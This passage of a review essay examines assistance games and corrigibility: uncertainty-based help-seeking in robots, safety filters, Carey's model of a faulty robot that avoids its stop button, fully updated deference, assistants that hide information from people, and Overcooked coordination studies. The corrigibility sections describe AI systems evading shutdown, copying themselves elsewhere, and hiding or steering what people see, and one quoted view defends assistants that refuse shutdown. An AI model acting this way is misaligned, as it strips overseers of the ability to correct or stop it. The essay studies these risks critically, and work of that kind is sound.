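4. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose, and the person can halt the robot if the right option is missing.

Language models are often confident and wrong, so Ren and colleagues set the threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that works even if the scores are poor. They label the correct option in N = 400 example scenarios, which takes an hour and a half for one-step tasks and about four hours for longer ones. For each scenario they compute 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct option. For a success rate of 1 − ε, they rank these numbers from lowest to highest and take the one in position

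⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

For a target of 85%, this is the 341st of the 400. If that number is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.2. In new scenarios of the same kind, the options it keeps will include the correct one at least 85% of the time. Ren and colleagues make the threshold slightly stricter, to allow for an unlucky choice of examples. With confidences of 0.55 for the plastic bowl and 0.35 for the metal one, the robot keeps both options and asks, but with 0.90 and 0.05 it keeps only the plastic bowl and goes ahead.

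"Robots That Ask for Help" compares KnowNo with a simpler method that takes the model's confidence scores at face value and adds options until their total confidence reaches a target. The paper adjusts the simpler method so that both choose correct plans equally often.

| Task with a real robot | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | How often it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food on a table | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
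| | Simpler method | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Jobs in an office kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Asking nearly doubled the robot's success rate at sorting food. But it asked at least once in 92% of those trials, which might annoy an owner. The guarantee also assumes that people always answer correctly.

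A KnowNo robot, like the robot in the off-switch game, hands over a decision when it is unsure. It does so because its designers chose a threshold, whereas the off-switch robot waits because the person's answer raises its expected payoff. The threshold also ignores the stakes. Starting a fire and fetching the wrong drink each count as one failure, so a robot that is 95% sure treats both decisions alike. The guarantee covers only scenarios like the 400 examples, which is a serious limit for a robot capable enough to get into situations nobody thought to sample. A person can halt a KnowNo robot, but the robot needs no reason to allow this because it has no way to prevent it.

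Later researchers have mostly tried to make robots ask fewer unnecessary questions. *LBAP* (2024) adds a check on whether each step is feasible. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) has the robot first infer what the person might mean, and then how well each behaviour fits each meaning. This brings back an explicit model of the person's intent, and the robot asks less often.

Robots controlled by vision-language-action models have no written list of options to choose from. *INSIGHT* (2025) trains a second network that uses the uncertainty in the model's individual outputs to recognise when the robot needs help. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sets its threshold by running whole tasks, because one uncertain movement early on can ruin the rest of the task.

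*Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) comes closest to an assistance game. One version of its robot plans ahead and weighs what it could learn from a question against the downside of asking, so it asks because the answer would be useful. All of these robots still choose when to consult a person.

### Planning for the worst

Control engineers, who design safety systems for aircraft and cars, have another way to deal with uncertainty about people. In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) argue for combining these engineers' methods with those of AI safety. They distinguish people's values, which an AI system should satisfy as well as it can, from their needs, which it must never violate.

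Their main tool is a safety filter, which checks each action before the machine takes it and allows it only if a fallback plan could still keep people safe afterwards. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second towards stopped traffic 100 metres away, and needs 75 metres to stop. Another second at that speed would be harmless in itself, but it would leave only 70 metres, so the filter brakes now.

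To make this work with people, Bajcsy and Fisac imagine an opponent who picks the worst thing a person might plausibly do:

V = max over the AI's policies, min over people's behaviour, min over time, of the safety margin

The margin is negative when someone's critical need has been violated, so the situation is safe if V is at least 0. In their example, a child asks a chatbot how to make popcorn. Telling the child to get a bowl does no immediate harm, but the child might put a metal one in the microwave, so the filter changes the advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

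In an assistance game, a machine that is uncertain about a person has a reason to learn more from them, while a machine with this filter has a reason to prepare for anything they might do. The filter still works if the person is careless or hasn't noticed the danger, whereas the off-switch game depends heavily on how often the person makes mistakes. A machine with the filter may learn what people need from their behaviour, but it has no particular reason to let them decide.

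Bajcsy and Fisac prove that a machine that starts out safe will stay safe, provided that people behave within the assumed limits. But "safe" here means safe according to the machine's model, so this method also fails if the model is wrong. For example, a chatbot that doesn't recognise psychological harm can't filter it out. The method could still protect a veto in a way the off-switch game can't. If a designer listed "nobody can switch the machine off" as a failure, the filter would block any action that it predicted could lead there, however sure the machine was about its goals.

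### Can a robot avoid its stop button?

The veto may be missing because a laboratory robot can't disable its stop button, so the question never comes up. This is plausible for a robot arm bolted to a table.

A small model in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows where this explanation fails. A robot can take a safe action, worth 1 to the person, or a risky one, worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programming error flips a sign and the robot calculates 2 + 52θ instead. When θ is 1, this faulty robot calculates that the risky action is worth 54, although it is actually worth −50. This happens in 5% of games, and the resulting loss averages 2.5 across all games, which is more than the person can gain from the others.

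Letting the person order a shutdown doesn't help. The robot can learn about θ from the order, but it already believes that the risky action is good for either value of θ, because its model doesn't allow for the sign being wrong. If engineers hard-wire the robot to obey shutdown orders, the person can order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys. The average result is then 0.9.

Carey then adds a route that avoids the place where the button works. The faulty robot takes it, and the average becomes negative again. The robot can avoid being shut down without tampering with the button by staying away from where people can use it. A bolted-down arm can't do this, but a mobile robot might, and so might a software agent that can copy itself to another computer.

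The explanation also doesn't account for why so few roboticists have modelled the veto. An out-of-reach stop button explains why nobody runs the experiment on a robot arm, but studying the veto doesn't require a physical robot. Milli and colleagues used simulations, and Carey used a few diagrams. Robots also already override people in other ways. Reddy and colleagues' copilot replaces a pilot's commands, and Wang and colleagues' coach can take over a learner's drone completely. A simpler reason so few roboticists have modelled the veto is probably that none of their users had the problem.

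Carey mainly criticized the theory. A machine is corrigible if it accepts correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares an incorrigible machine to an employee crafty enough to block every attempt to fire them. Carey tried two ways to make the faulty robot corrigible. A large reward for shutting down was useless because it made even a working robot shut down. A reward exactly equal to what the robot would have received by carrying on worked if avoiding the button reduced its total reward, but failed if avoiding the button brought a tiny gain, for instance because the robot had another use for the button's parts.

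Milli and colleagues' test for missing features doesn't catch every fault either. Suppose a robot can't tell a good action from a bad one and gives both the same label. It will seem to predict the person's orders perfectly, so it will pass the test and then do the bad action every time.

If Carey's robot had allowed for a sign error, the shutdown order would have been evidence of one. But the designers would have to anticipate every such mistake, and Carey argues that no machine could reason about all of them. He wanted the stop button to depend on one small piece of code that engineers can verify, and thought it feasible to describe such a system within CIRL.

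### Fully updated deference

Carey's robot has the wrong model from the start, whereas Eliezer Yudkowsky's "problem of fully updated deference" arises as a robot learns. In the off-switch game, the robot lets the person decide whether to switch it off because the person knows something it doesn't. This reason weakens as the robot learns more, and eventually it learns nothing new from a shutdown order. Even before then, it might do better by staying on and watching people than by letting them switch it off.

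Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the dispute over this idea between CHAI and Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It gives the example of an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, but isn't sure which colour that is. This AI has a reason to listen to what people say about colours, but not to their objections to paperclips.

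Rohin Shah has replied that people may want an assistant that refuses to be turned off, just as parents who care about their toddler would not grant its wish, made in a rage, that they were dead. He also sees nothing wrong with a machine that ends up pursuing a fixed goal, as long as the goal is the right one. A machine with billions of years ahead of it would have time to spend a thousand years learning one more fact about what people value.

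But Shah accepts that a slightly wrong model of how people's behaviour reflects their values could give a machine a slightly wrong goal, and that this might be enough to cause a catastrophe. He isn't certain, because people provide a great deal of evidence that they don't want to be killed, and a machine would have to misread all of it.

Shah's toddler example is convincing when the machine understands the situation better than the person does. Carey and Yudkowsky are worried about a machine that wrongly believes it does. People want a stop button mainly in case the machine has learned the wrong goal, and they get little protection if its deference depends on having learned the right one. Uncertainty is therefore a good reason for a machine to listen while it learns, but it is a poor substitute for a stop button. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* finds a related limit even without a programming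 error. If the same action is best for two goals, a robot using ordinary IRL can't become sure which goal is the true one by seeing that action.

Other assumptions matter even when the model is right. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, credit Freedman and Gleave with showing that the off-switch result holds only if asking for human feedback loses the robot nothing. The robot that was 60% sure of its action gained 4 by waiting for a reliable person, so it would wait only if asking lost it less than 4. At 95% sure, it would gain only 0.5 by waiting. A household robot that checked before picking up every mug would be too annoying to use, so a useful one must sometimes act without asking.

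Freedman and Gleave also studied games with many rounds. If a person rejects the robot's idea and tells it to switch off, the robot may prefer to skip a turn and suggest something else. Letting the person answer "wait" solves this, because they can then save "off" for when the robot has nothing useful to offer. In most of their examples, the robot paused or looked for more information, and was unlikely to do what the person had just rejected. They suggested treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. Their findings are reassuring about costs and repeated play, but much less so about Carey's faulty robot, which goes ahead with the harmful action.

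### When the machine knows more

The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber and colleagues dropped this assumption. In their example, an assistant has some code for deleting files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which kind of code it has. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

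| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

All four combinations are equally likely. If the assistant always asks before running the code, the person does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75. So the best assistant runs the code without asking half the time, even though the person is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

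If the assistant could tell the person which code it had, always asking would be worth 2. In general, an assistant loses nothing by always deferring if the person knows everything relevant that the assistant knows. An assistant never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows, including what they want, as a fully updated machine does.

Between these extremes, sensible precautions can backfire. In a version with three operating systems, giving the person more precise information makes the assistant ask less often. Adding one message to a limited vocabulary can turn an assistant that always asks into one that hardly ever does.

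Garber and colleagues argue that these policies are a concern, even though they are the best ones for the stated payoffs, because the payoffs may leave out some of what people care about. They don't know how often such cases would come up in practice.

A veto is also less useful if the machine controls what the person sees. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) found three reasons why an assistant with the right goals might hide information. One is to communicate what it knows. If a person is choosing from a list of software versions and only the assistant knows which ones will work, it can help by removing the others.

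An assistant might also disguise one of two similar computers as a different type to learn from the person's choice which type they want. This is useful when the person simply picks the best computer on offer, without trying to signal anything to the assistant.

The assistant may also have reason to hide information to make a decision easier. Suppose one of two settings is worth nothing and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual gives the exact value, while a summary says only which setting is better, so the person expects that setting to be worth 4. In the usual model of human error, with β = 1, people make more mistakes when the difference between their options is small. Their choices are worth about 3.86 on average with the manual and 3.93 with the summary, so the assistant should hide the manual.

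Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather than deception, because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs. They prove that the assistant has no need to hide things if the person reasons perfectly and both sides can communicate freely. Real people can't reason perfectly or communicate freely, and they seldom know a machine's policy. The assistant can also have an incentive to reveal information. In another example, the best assistant turns on error messages that were off by default, so that the person won't run an experiment on software that failed to install.

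### Protecting the switch without uncertainty

Robotics has mostly kept the machine's uncertainty about what people want but left out the person's power to veto its actions. Some recent theory keeps the veto without relying on that uncertainty. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the off-switch result works only for a machine that is already trying to satisfy a person, which nobody knows how to guarantee. It proposes a way to modify any goal so that a machine pursuing it will accept shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) starts from Garber and colleagues' game but gives the machine explicit safety rewards, including one for keeping the switch working. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), a machine and a person learn when human oversight is worth using, without the machine learning the person's preferences.

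These methods are less elegant than the off-switch game, in which deference follows from the machine's goal of helping. But they don't weaken as the machine becomes more certain about what people want, which is the case Yudkowsky worried about.

Other theorists still use the assistance game. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of it, in which the machine can block or cause its own shutdown.

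Agreement has also weakened about what a machine should do when someone tells it to stop. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the answer depends on the circumstances, and that a machine may sometimes be right to encourage its own shutdown if carrying on would lead to catastrophe.

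## Is teamwork in cooking games still an assistance game?

An assistant has to work out what a person wants and coordinate its actions with theirs. A robot that knows its owner wants soup can still get in the way at the stove. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) studied coordination by itself. They built a simple version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and serve as much soup as they can. Abbeel and Dragan, who had co-written the CIRL paper, also co-wrote this paper.

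The game became a standard test of zero-shot coordination, an agent's ability to work well with partners it never trained with. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 700 papers that use it this way.

### Why self-play fails when players share a reward

In self-play, an AI learns a game by playing with copies of itself. Programs trained this way have beaten the best human players at Go and other competitive games without playing a human in training. Carroll and colleagues use two small game trees to explain why self-play is riskier when the players are on the same side. In both trees the AI moves first and the human replies.

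The first game is zero-sum, so whatever one player gains, the other loses. The AI goes right because it calculates that the human's best reply will leave it with 3, more than it would get by going left. If the human then makes a mistake, the AI gets 7. An opponent's mistake can only help the AI, so a strategy that guarantees it 3 against a perfect opponent guarantees it at least 3 against any opponent.

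In the second game, both players get the same payoff. The AI goes left because the best outcome there is worth 8. If the human then makes a mistake, both get 1, the lowest payoff in the game.

Suppose going right in the second game were worth 5 whatever the human did. Going left would then be better only if the human picked the correct reply more than 4/7 of the time (about 57%). An AI that has only played with itself acts as if the human will always pick the correct reply.

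Copies of an AI can also settle on private conventions. In the card game Hanabi, where players give each other hints, agents that trained together learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which a human partner would have no way of knowing.

### The 2019 experiment

To make soup, the cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each soup earns both players 20 points. Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchens:

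- *Cramped Room* is so small that the players easily collide.
- *Asymmetric Advantages* puts each player closer to different things, so they do best by dividing the work to suit.
- *Coordination Ring* is a loop in which the players have to travel between opposite corners without blocking each other.
- *Forced Coordination* separates the players so that neither can serve a soup alone.
- *Counter Circuit* is a longer loop around a counter. Passing onions across the counter is faster than carrying them round, but this isn't obvious.

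They then recorded pairs of people playing online and kept about 16 games per kitchen. They split the recordings in half and trained a neural network on each half to predict a person's next action, a method called behaviour cloning. They trained the AI with one network as its partner and tested it with the other, which stood in for an unfamiliar human.

The researchers compared agents that didn't use the human imitation model with agents that did. The first group included an agent trained by self-play, agents from a small population that had trained together, and a planner that worked out the best joint plan and assumed its partner would follow it. In the second group, the main agent learned by trial and error with the imitation model as its partner, and a planner used the model to predict what its partner would do.

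The self-play and population agents did extremely well when paired with themselves but far worse with the stand-in human. They struggled even to match a network that just imitated people. The agent that had practised with the imitation human did much better.

The planners were more sensitive to errors in the human model. A planner that knew exactly how its partner would act did well. But when its model came from the other half of the recordings, the two players often got stuck repeating the same moves until the game ended. A human model that was only slightly wrong could therefore be worse than a crude one used with a more flexible method. (The planners' partners always chose their most likely action, which made such loops more common.)

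Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The human-aware agent did significantly better overall than the self-play and population agents. It scored higher than both in three kitchens and about the same as the better one in the other two. Its lead was smaller than in simulation, probably because people could adapt to the other agents' habits. In Cramped Room, for example, the self-play agent always delivered soup by the same route, even when somebody was standing in it, and people learned to stay out of the way. In Coordination Ring, it kept colliding with people until they gave way.

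The result depends somewhat on which games are included. Carroll and colleagues left out 41 games, including many in which people mostly watched the AI or obstructed it, which they suspected was an attempt to find out where it would break. With those games included, the advantage over the population agents was still significant, but the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). Leaving them out is reasonable in a study of cooperation, but people trying to break the AI may have been the most informative partners for studying safety.

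### What the game leaves out

Both players know from the start that a soup is worth 20 points. In CIRL terms, θ has only one possible value, so the AI can't learn anything about the goal from the human's actions.

This also removes the AI's reason to defer to the human. The game doesn't include this choice, but suppose the AI could either serve a soup immediately, for a reward of 20, or wait for the human's approval. If the human wrongly refuses with probability e, waiting is worth 20 × (1 − e) on average. That is less than 20 unless the human never wrongly refuses, in which case the two options are equal.

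The AI is uncertain about how its partner will play. It can learn from their movements whether they are skilled, which way round the counter they like to go and which pot they use. So human actions are still evidence, but about behaviour instead of goals. The other three features of the safety argument are missing: the hidden reward, the veto the machine could resist, and the claim that the approach would still work for machines more capable than people.

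Unlike CIRL, the game requires the AI to work with people who haven't agreed on a code with it in advance.

Readers of the 2019 paper would have had trouble seeing the connection, because its reference list omits the CIRL paper. The list does include Abbeel's work on apprenticeship learning, Javdani and colleagues' work on shared autonomy, and a more recent paper by Hadfield-Menell and Dragan. The paper's acknowledgments also include researchers at CHAI, and Open Philanthropy and the National Science Foundation helped fund the work.

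Shah made the connection in a forum post for people interested in AI alignment. He gave three reasons the work might matter and told readers to think of them as "rationalizations of the research after the fact".

His first reason was that assistance games are extremely hard to solve, because deep reinforcement learning struggles to learn preferences and coordination at the same time. Researchers could therefore work on the two separately. Most work on "the CIRL agenda" had studied how to learn preferences and simplified away the second player. Shah and his colleagues instead studied coordination and assumed that the AI already knew the true reward. He thought an approach based on assistance games would need both, though he was unsure whether it was the right approach and didn't expect it to solve every problem.

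His second reason was a general intuition that AI systems should be able to coordinate with agents unlike themselves. He had no specific explanation of how this would help.

Shah expected the third reason to matter most. If researchers run into the problems of human-AI collaboration sooner, they will have more time to fix them. He and Carroll, mostly Carroll, had spent a lot of time cleaning up the code and preparing clear figures and a blog post so that others would take up the problem. Shah said he wouldn't be too surprised if people used the game for something else.

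The first argument is the most specific, and it makes the study part of a larger safety project. But solving the two halves of the problem separately doesn't automatically solve the whole, because an AI that is learning what somebody wants has to act before it knows, and its actions affect what the person does next. Someone still has to combine the halves, as *AssistanceZero* did with hidden building goals in Minecraft. The third argument has done well on uptake, since hundreds of papers followed, but it is harder to say whether those papers found problems that matter for safety.

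### Practising with many partners

A commenter on Shah's post asked whether an AI could skip learning about humans and learn to adapt to whoever was there. Shah replied that the more kinds of partner an AI must be ready for, the less well it can coordinate with any of them. Two people who must both say "heads" or both say "tails" without conferring can probably manage it, but nobody could do so with a completely arbitrary partner.

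Two years later, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, showed that in Overcooked the reader's idea worked surprisingly well. Their method, fictitious co-play, has three steps:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random start, so that they can develop different habits.
2. Keep three versions of each: one from before training, one from the point where it earned half its final reward, and the finished agent.
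3. Train a new agent with all 96 of these as partners. They no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

Including unskilled partners in training made a large difference. With an imitation human, the new agent's team delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 when the agent had trained only with the finished agents. With a partner that hadn't been trained at all, the team averaged 8.6 soups, compared with 1.0 when the agent had trained only with the finished agents.

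Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each with a mixture of agents. People delivered more soups with the co-play agent than with any other agent, including one trained with a model that imitated human play, and they preferred it as a partner. The co-play agent used the two pots almost equally, as people do, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

This weakens the 2019 conclusion that an AI needs to learn about humans to work with them. The comparison may be a little unfair, because Strouse and colleagues recorded only five human games per kitchen, compared with about 16 in 2019. But their imitations of people did better than the earlier ones in three kitchens and worse in two, so poor imitations probably don't explain the whole difference.

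The researchers acknowledge that their method needs a "known and fixed reward function" and that they did not design the agents to infer human preferences in general. They also say that nothing guarantees an agent's behaviour will fit its partner's preferences or welfare, and they name value alignment as a challenge for this kind of work. DeepMind was the only funder, and Shah commented on a draft.

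Other researchers looked for better practice partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) deliberately trained partners whose habits did not fit together. In Coordination Ring, its agent was the only one that scored higher with people than an expert human did on average (p = 0.045). *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) brought some human data back by training a model to generate new partners from simulated players and a small number of human games.

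### How much coordination do the kitchens need?

An agent can fail with a stranger because their habits conflict, or because the stranger creates a situation the agent has never seen, such as a plate in an unusual place. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) argued in *OvercookedV2* that unfamiliar situations cause most failures in the original Overcooked kitchens.

They trained ten agents separately by self-play and compared how each did with a copy of itself and with the other nine. Then they repeated the training, changing only the starting points for practice, which they took from situations that came up when mismatched agents played together. Each agent still practised only with itself, so it couldn't learn another agent's habits.

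| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play, with itself | Ordinary self-play, with a stranger | Varied starts, with itself | Varied starts, with a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Two kitchens had no real gap to explain. In the other three, varied starts greatly improved scores with strangers, and no pair failed completely any more. Gessler and colleagues concluded that the original game is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination.

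Their evidence is strongest for Forced Coordination, where the gap almost disappeared. In Coordination Ring it shrank only from 118 to 71, so some conflict between habits may remain. The unfamiliar partners were also AIs trained in the same way, and people are even less familiar to the agents. When people played with the 2019 agents in Cramped Room and left plates on several counters, the agents sometimes stood in a corner or kept picking up and putting down the same onion.

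Carroll and colleagues had considered whether practising with an imitation human helped only because the imitation was erratic and so exposed the AI to more situations. They thought this unlikely, but suggested testing it by training one agent through self-play on many different kitchens and seeing whether it then worked well with people.

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, trained an agent on kitchens from a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ different solvable ones. The agent practised only with itself and never saw the five original kitchens. On 100 other new kitchens, it could still make soup with unfamiliar partners, while agents trained in a single kitchen scored zero, however varied their practice partners had been.

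Eighty people then played in the two hardest original kitchens. Teams with the new agent scored higher than teams with fictitious co-play but lower than teams with E3T, a self-play method that adds randomness to the practice partner and learns to predict its actions. E3T had the advantage of training in the kitchen it played in. People still preferred the new agent, which had trained on many kitchens. They found it the least frustrating and the most willing to adapt, and it bumped into them least often.

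Zhang and colleagues combined varied kitchens with varied partners, which Jha and colleagues had tried without much success. To make this work, Zhang's team had the agent also predict what the kitchen would look like one step later, which it can't do well without anticipating its partner. In a study with 73 people in the same two kitchens, the new agent scored higher than all the earlier methods they tested, including the one trained only on varied kitchens. People also found it less frustrating.

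The gain was clearest in a simpler game where two players had to meet at one of two goals. When both the partner and the goal positions were unfamiliar, the agent that had practised only with itself scored about half as much as the new agent. So practising in varied surroundings doesn't completely replace practising with varied partners.

These results are useful for building kitchen robots, but they move the research further from assistance games. When an AI knows the reward, it can learn to be a good partner from enough variety in training, without a model of human behaviour. This doesn't work when the reward is hidden, because the AI can't learn whether a particular person wants soup by practising in 10¹⁷ kitchens.

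Zhang and colleagues also found that their agent's internal state contained information about its partners' skill. That fits *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025), which tests agents in Overcooked kitchens where the best policy depends on the partner's hidden traits. A partner's skill affects how much soup the team can make, but a partner's wishes affect the score only if they change how that person cooks. An agent with a fixed reward therefore has little reason to represent wishes that don't affect the cooking.

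### Did any version bring back hidden goals?

Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, came close. They added a kitchen where cooks can make onion or tomato soup, but tomatoes take much longer to fetch. All the practice partners in fictitious co-play learned to make only onion soup, so the final agent did too. If a person who dislikes onions starts a pot of tomato soup, this agent adds onions, which makes the soup worth nothing.

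Their solution was to give each practice partner its own hidden reward. A partner might get extra points for picking up tomatoes or lose points for touching onions. They generated many such partners at random, removed the ones that behaved alike, and trained the final agent with the rest. It scored higher with real people than agents trained by earlier methods, and people rated it the most helpful.

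Yu and colleagues cite the CIRL paper among models of people with hidden goals, but their game has two rewards where CIRL has one. The partner maximises the hidden reward, and the AI still maximises the points. It helps with the tomato soup because a finished tomato soup earns more points than a ruined one. If somebody wanted to stop cooking and tidy up, a CIRL robot that worked this out would help them, but the agent trained by Yu and colleagues would go on making soup because tidying earns no points.

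Yu and colleagues use hidden goals to produce varied behaviour. They prove that any fixed way of playing is a best response under some hidden reward, so random rewards can generate every kind of partner that doesn't adapt. This result is a problem for assistance games, because if every behaviour has some reward that explains it, behaviour alone can't show which reward a person has.

An "unknown task" is sometimes just an unknown teammate. In the Overcooked test in *Assisting Unknown Teammates in Unknown Tasks* (2022), each "task" is a different teammate. The helper has to identify the teammate and adapt, but the reward for delivering a soup is always 15.

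*OvercookedV2* comes closest to the CIRL definition. Gessler and colleagues added several recipes and a sign that shows which one to cook, and in some kitchens only one player can see the sign. Both players get 20 points for the right soup and can lose 20 for the wrong one. The recipe corresponds to θ because it determines the shared reward and only one player knows it. Unlike in CIRL, the players see only part of the kitchen, and the recipe can change after a delivery.

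The kitchens differ in how the uninformed player can find out the recipe. In some, a player can press a button that reveals it but loses points for doing so. In others, the only feedback comes after a delivery, so the two players have to work out a code as they go. In a third group, *Demo Cook*, the uninformed player has to watch which ingredients the other puts in the pot.

Agents trained by ordinary self-play did very badly with strangers here. In the simpler kitchen with the button, they scored 154 with themselves and −55 with strangers. They had invented signals, such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter, to avoid the penalty for using the button. With a stranger who used different signals, they often stopped completely or kept delivering the wrong soup. Practising from varied starts raised the score with strangers only to −17, so this time unfamiliar situations weren't the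 main problem.

Gessler and colleagues also tried other-play, which shuffles the names of equivalent ingredients during training so that agents can't use them as a code. Agents trained this way scored 122 in self-play and 4 with unfamiliar partners. Fictitious co-play scored 64 and 46, respectively. In the simpler *Demo Cook* kitchen, varied starts worked best, with scores of 170 and 112. What somebody cooks is a more reliable clue than a private signal, because putting onions in the pot is part of making onion soup.

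This shows a weakness in CIRL's solution. Two players who have trained together can solve a game with a hidden goal almost perfectly by using signals that mean nothing to anybody else. A robot that learned to assist by playing both parts could mistake its owner's actions for those signals and confidently deliver the wrong thing.

Hiding the recipe from one player doesn't restore the safety argument, however. All the players in these tests were AIs, the player who knew the recipe had no way to stop the other, and the paper doesn't cite CIRL. A recipe is also much easier to learn than a person's values, because it comes from a short list that both players know. Researchers still find it difficult to get agents to infer the recipe. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses the simpler *Demo Cook* kitchen to test whether agents can infer it better if they also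 share information about what each is attending to.

| Work | What the AI doesn't know | What the AI tries to increase | Did people play? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | How its partner plays | Soups | Yes, 60 |
| Strouse and colleagues | Its partner's habits and skill | Soups | Yes, 114 |
| Yu and colleagues | Its partner's habits and preferences | Points in the game | Yes |
| Gessler and colleagues | The recipe, in some kitchens | Correct soups | No |
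| Jha and colleagues | Its partner and the kitchen | Soups | Yes, 80 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Its partner and the kitchen | Soups | Yes, 73 |

### Language models in the kitchen

A language model can play a cooking game without practice because it can use the written rules and what it has already learned about cooking and people. *Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a version of the game in which two language-model agents cooperate by sending each other messages. It scores how well the agents work together at each stage as well as whether they make the dish.

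*NestRL* (2026) has GPT-6.1 play as one of the cooks. A program called ProAgent turns the model's decisions into moves, using a short list of skills such as picking up an ingredient, chopping and delivering. The model plays ten rounds of five games. It has the same partner throughout each round and gets a summary of what both players did in that round's earlier games. Some partners also adapt to the model. The imitation humans in the 2019 study never learned, and Carroll and colleagues listed people who learn during the game as a problem for future work.

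In *CollabBench* (2026), a language model also plays the human. DeepSeek-V3.1 simulates players with different personalities, and GPT-5.2 and other models have to work with them. *CollabBench* also trains models, rewarding them for efficiency and for their effect on the partner's feelings, which goes beyond counting finished tasks. The researchers tested their trained model with real people too. Simulated players are easy to produce and vary, but as with every other imitation of people in this research, the agent may learn to please the simulation.

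*Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) turns a language model's reasoning into explicit rules for playing. It compares them with ProAgent and other methods, but leaves out a system that takes spoken-style commands from its partner, because an extra channel of communication would make it hard to tell which system played better. That is sensible for a comparison, but it means the test covers only silent teamwork. People usually tell an assistant what they want, and their instructions are some of the best evidence about a hidden goal.

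### What the games measure that matters for safety

Average scores can hide rare failures. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) borrowed the software engineering practice of writing small tests for unusual cases. Dragan and Shah were also on the team, and Open Philanthropy again helped fund the work.

Each test puts the agent in a situation where the right action is obvious. If a finished soup is on the counter, the agent should deliver it. If the partner insists on coming through, the agent should move. If the partner has stopped playing, the agent should take over their work, though it can notice this only by remembering what the partner has been doing.

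None of the agents trained by deep reinforcement learning scored above 65%. A hand-written planner that chose tasks by looking ahead scored 86% on unusual situations, 95% on unusual partners and 75% on partners it would need memory to recognise. Agents that started practice from situations in recorded human games did better on the tests, but their average reward stayed the same or fell, so someone who looked only at the average would have rejected the more reliable agent.

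Knott and colleagues argue that even trials with real people would miss many of these failures, because cases that seldom come up among a few dozen players would come up regularly among millions of users. The same argument applies outside cooking games, including to machines that could do much more harm. It is probably this research's most useful contribution to safety, and it doesn't depend on assistance games.

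Jha and colleagues point out that an AI can also score well by forcing people to adapt to it or by doing the work alone. Their own agent tended to follow people's lead, and they think this partly explains its lower score, since some people played badly. Following a person's bad plan is a mistake in a game that counts soups, but it might be the right choice in an assistance game, because the person may have a reason that the machine doesn't know about.

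The surveys in these studies are valuable because they record frustration, collisions and a feeling that the AI adapts, which are rough signs of whether the person still has some control over what happens. They still fall far short of testing deference. People can dislike an agent that keeps blocking their way, but they can't switch it off, and the agent has nothing to gain or lose from letting them.

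Some agents also try to change how their partner plays. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) observes that people in Overcooked often do the next available task without trying to improve the team's strategy. Its agents learn from recorded games how to steer such a partner towards better play, which is close to coaching when the reward is fixed and known.

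If the reward were hidden from the machine, its skill at steering people would be a problem, because it would partly cause the behavior it uses to infer what they want. If it blocks the onions until its partner reaches for a tomato, it learns very little about which soup the partner likes.

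## Can assistance games be solved at a useful scale?

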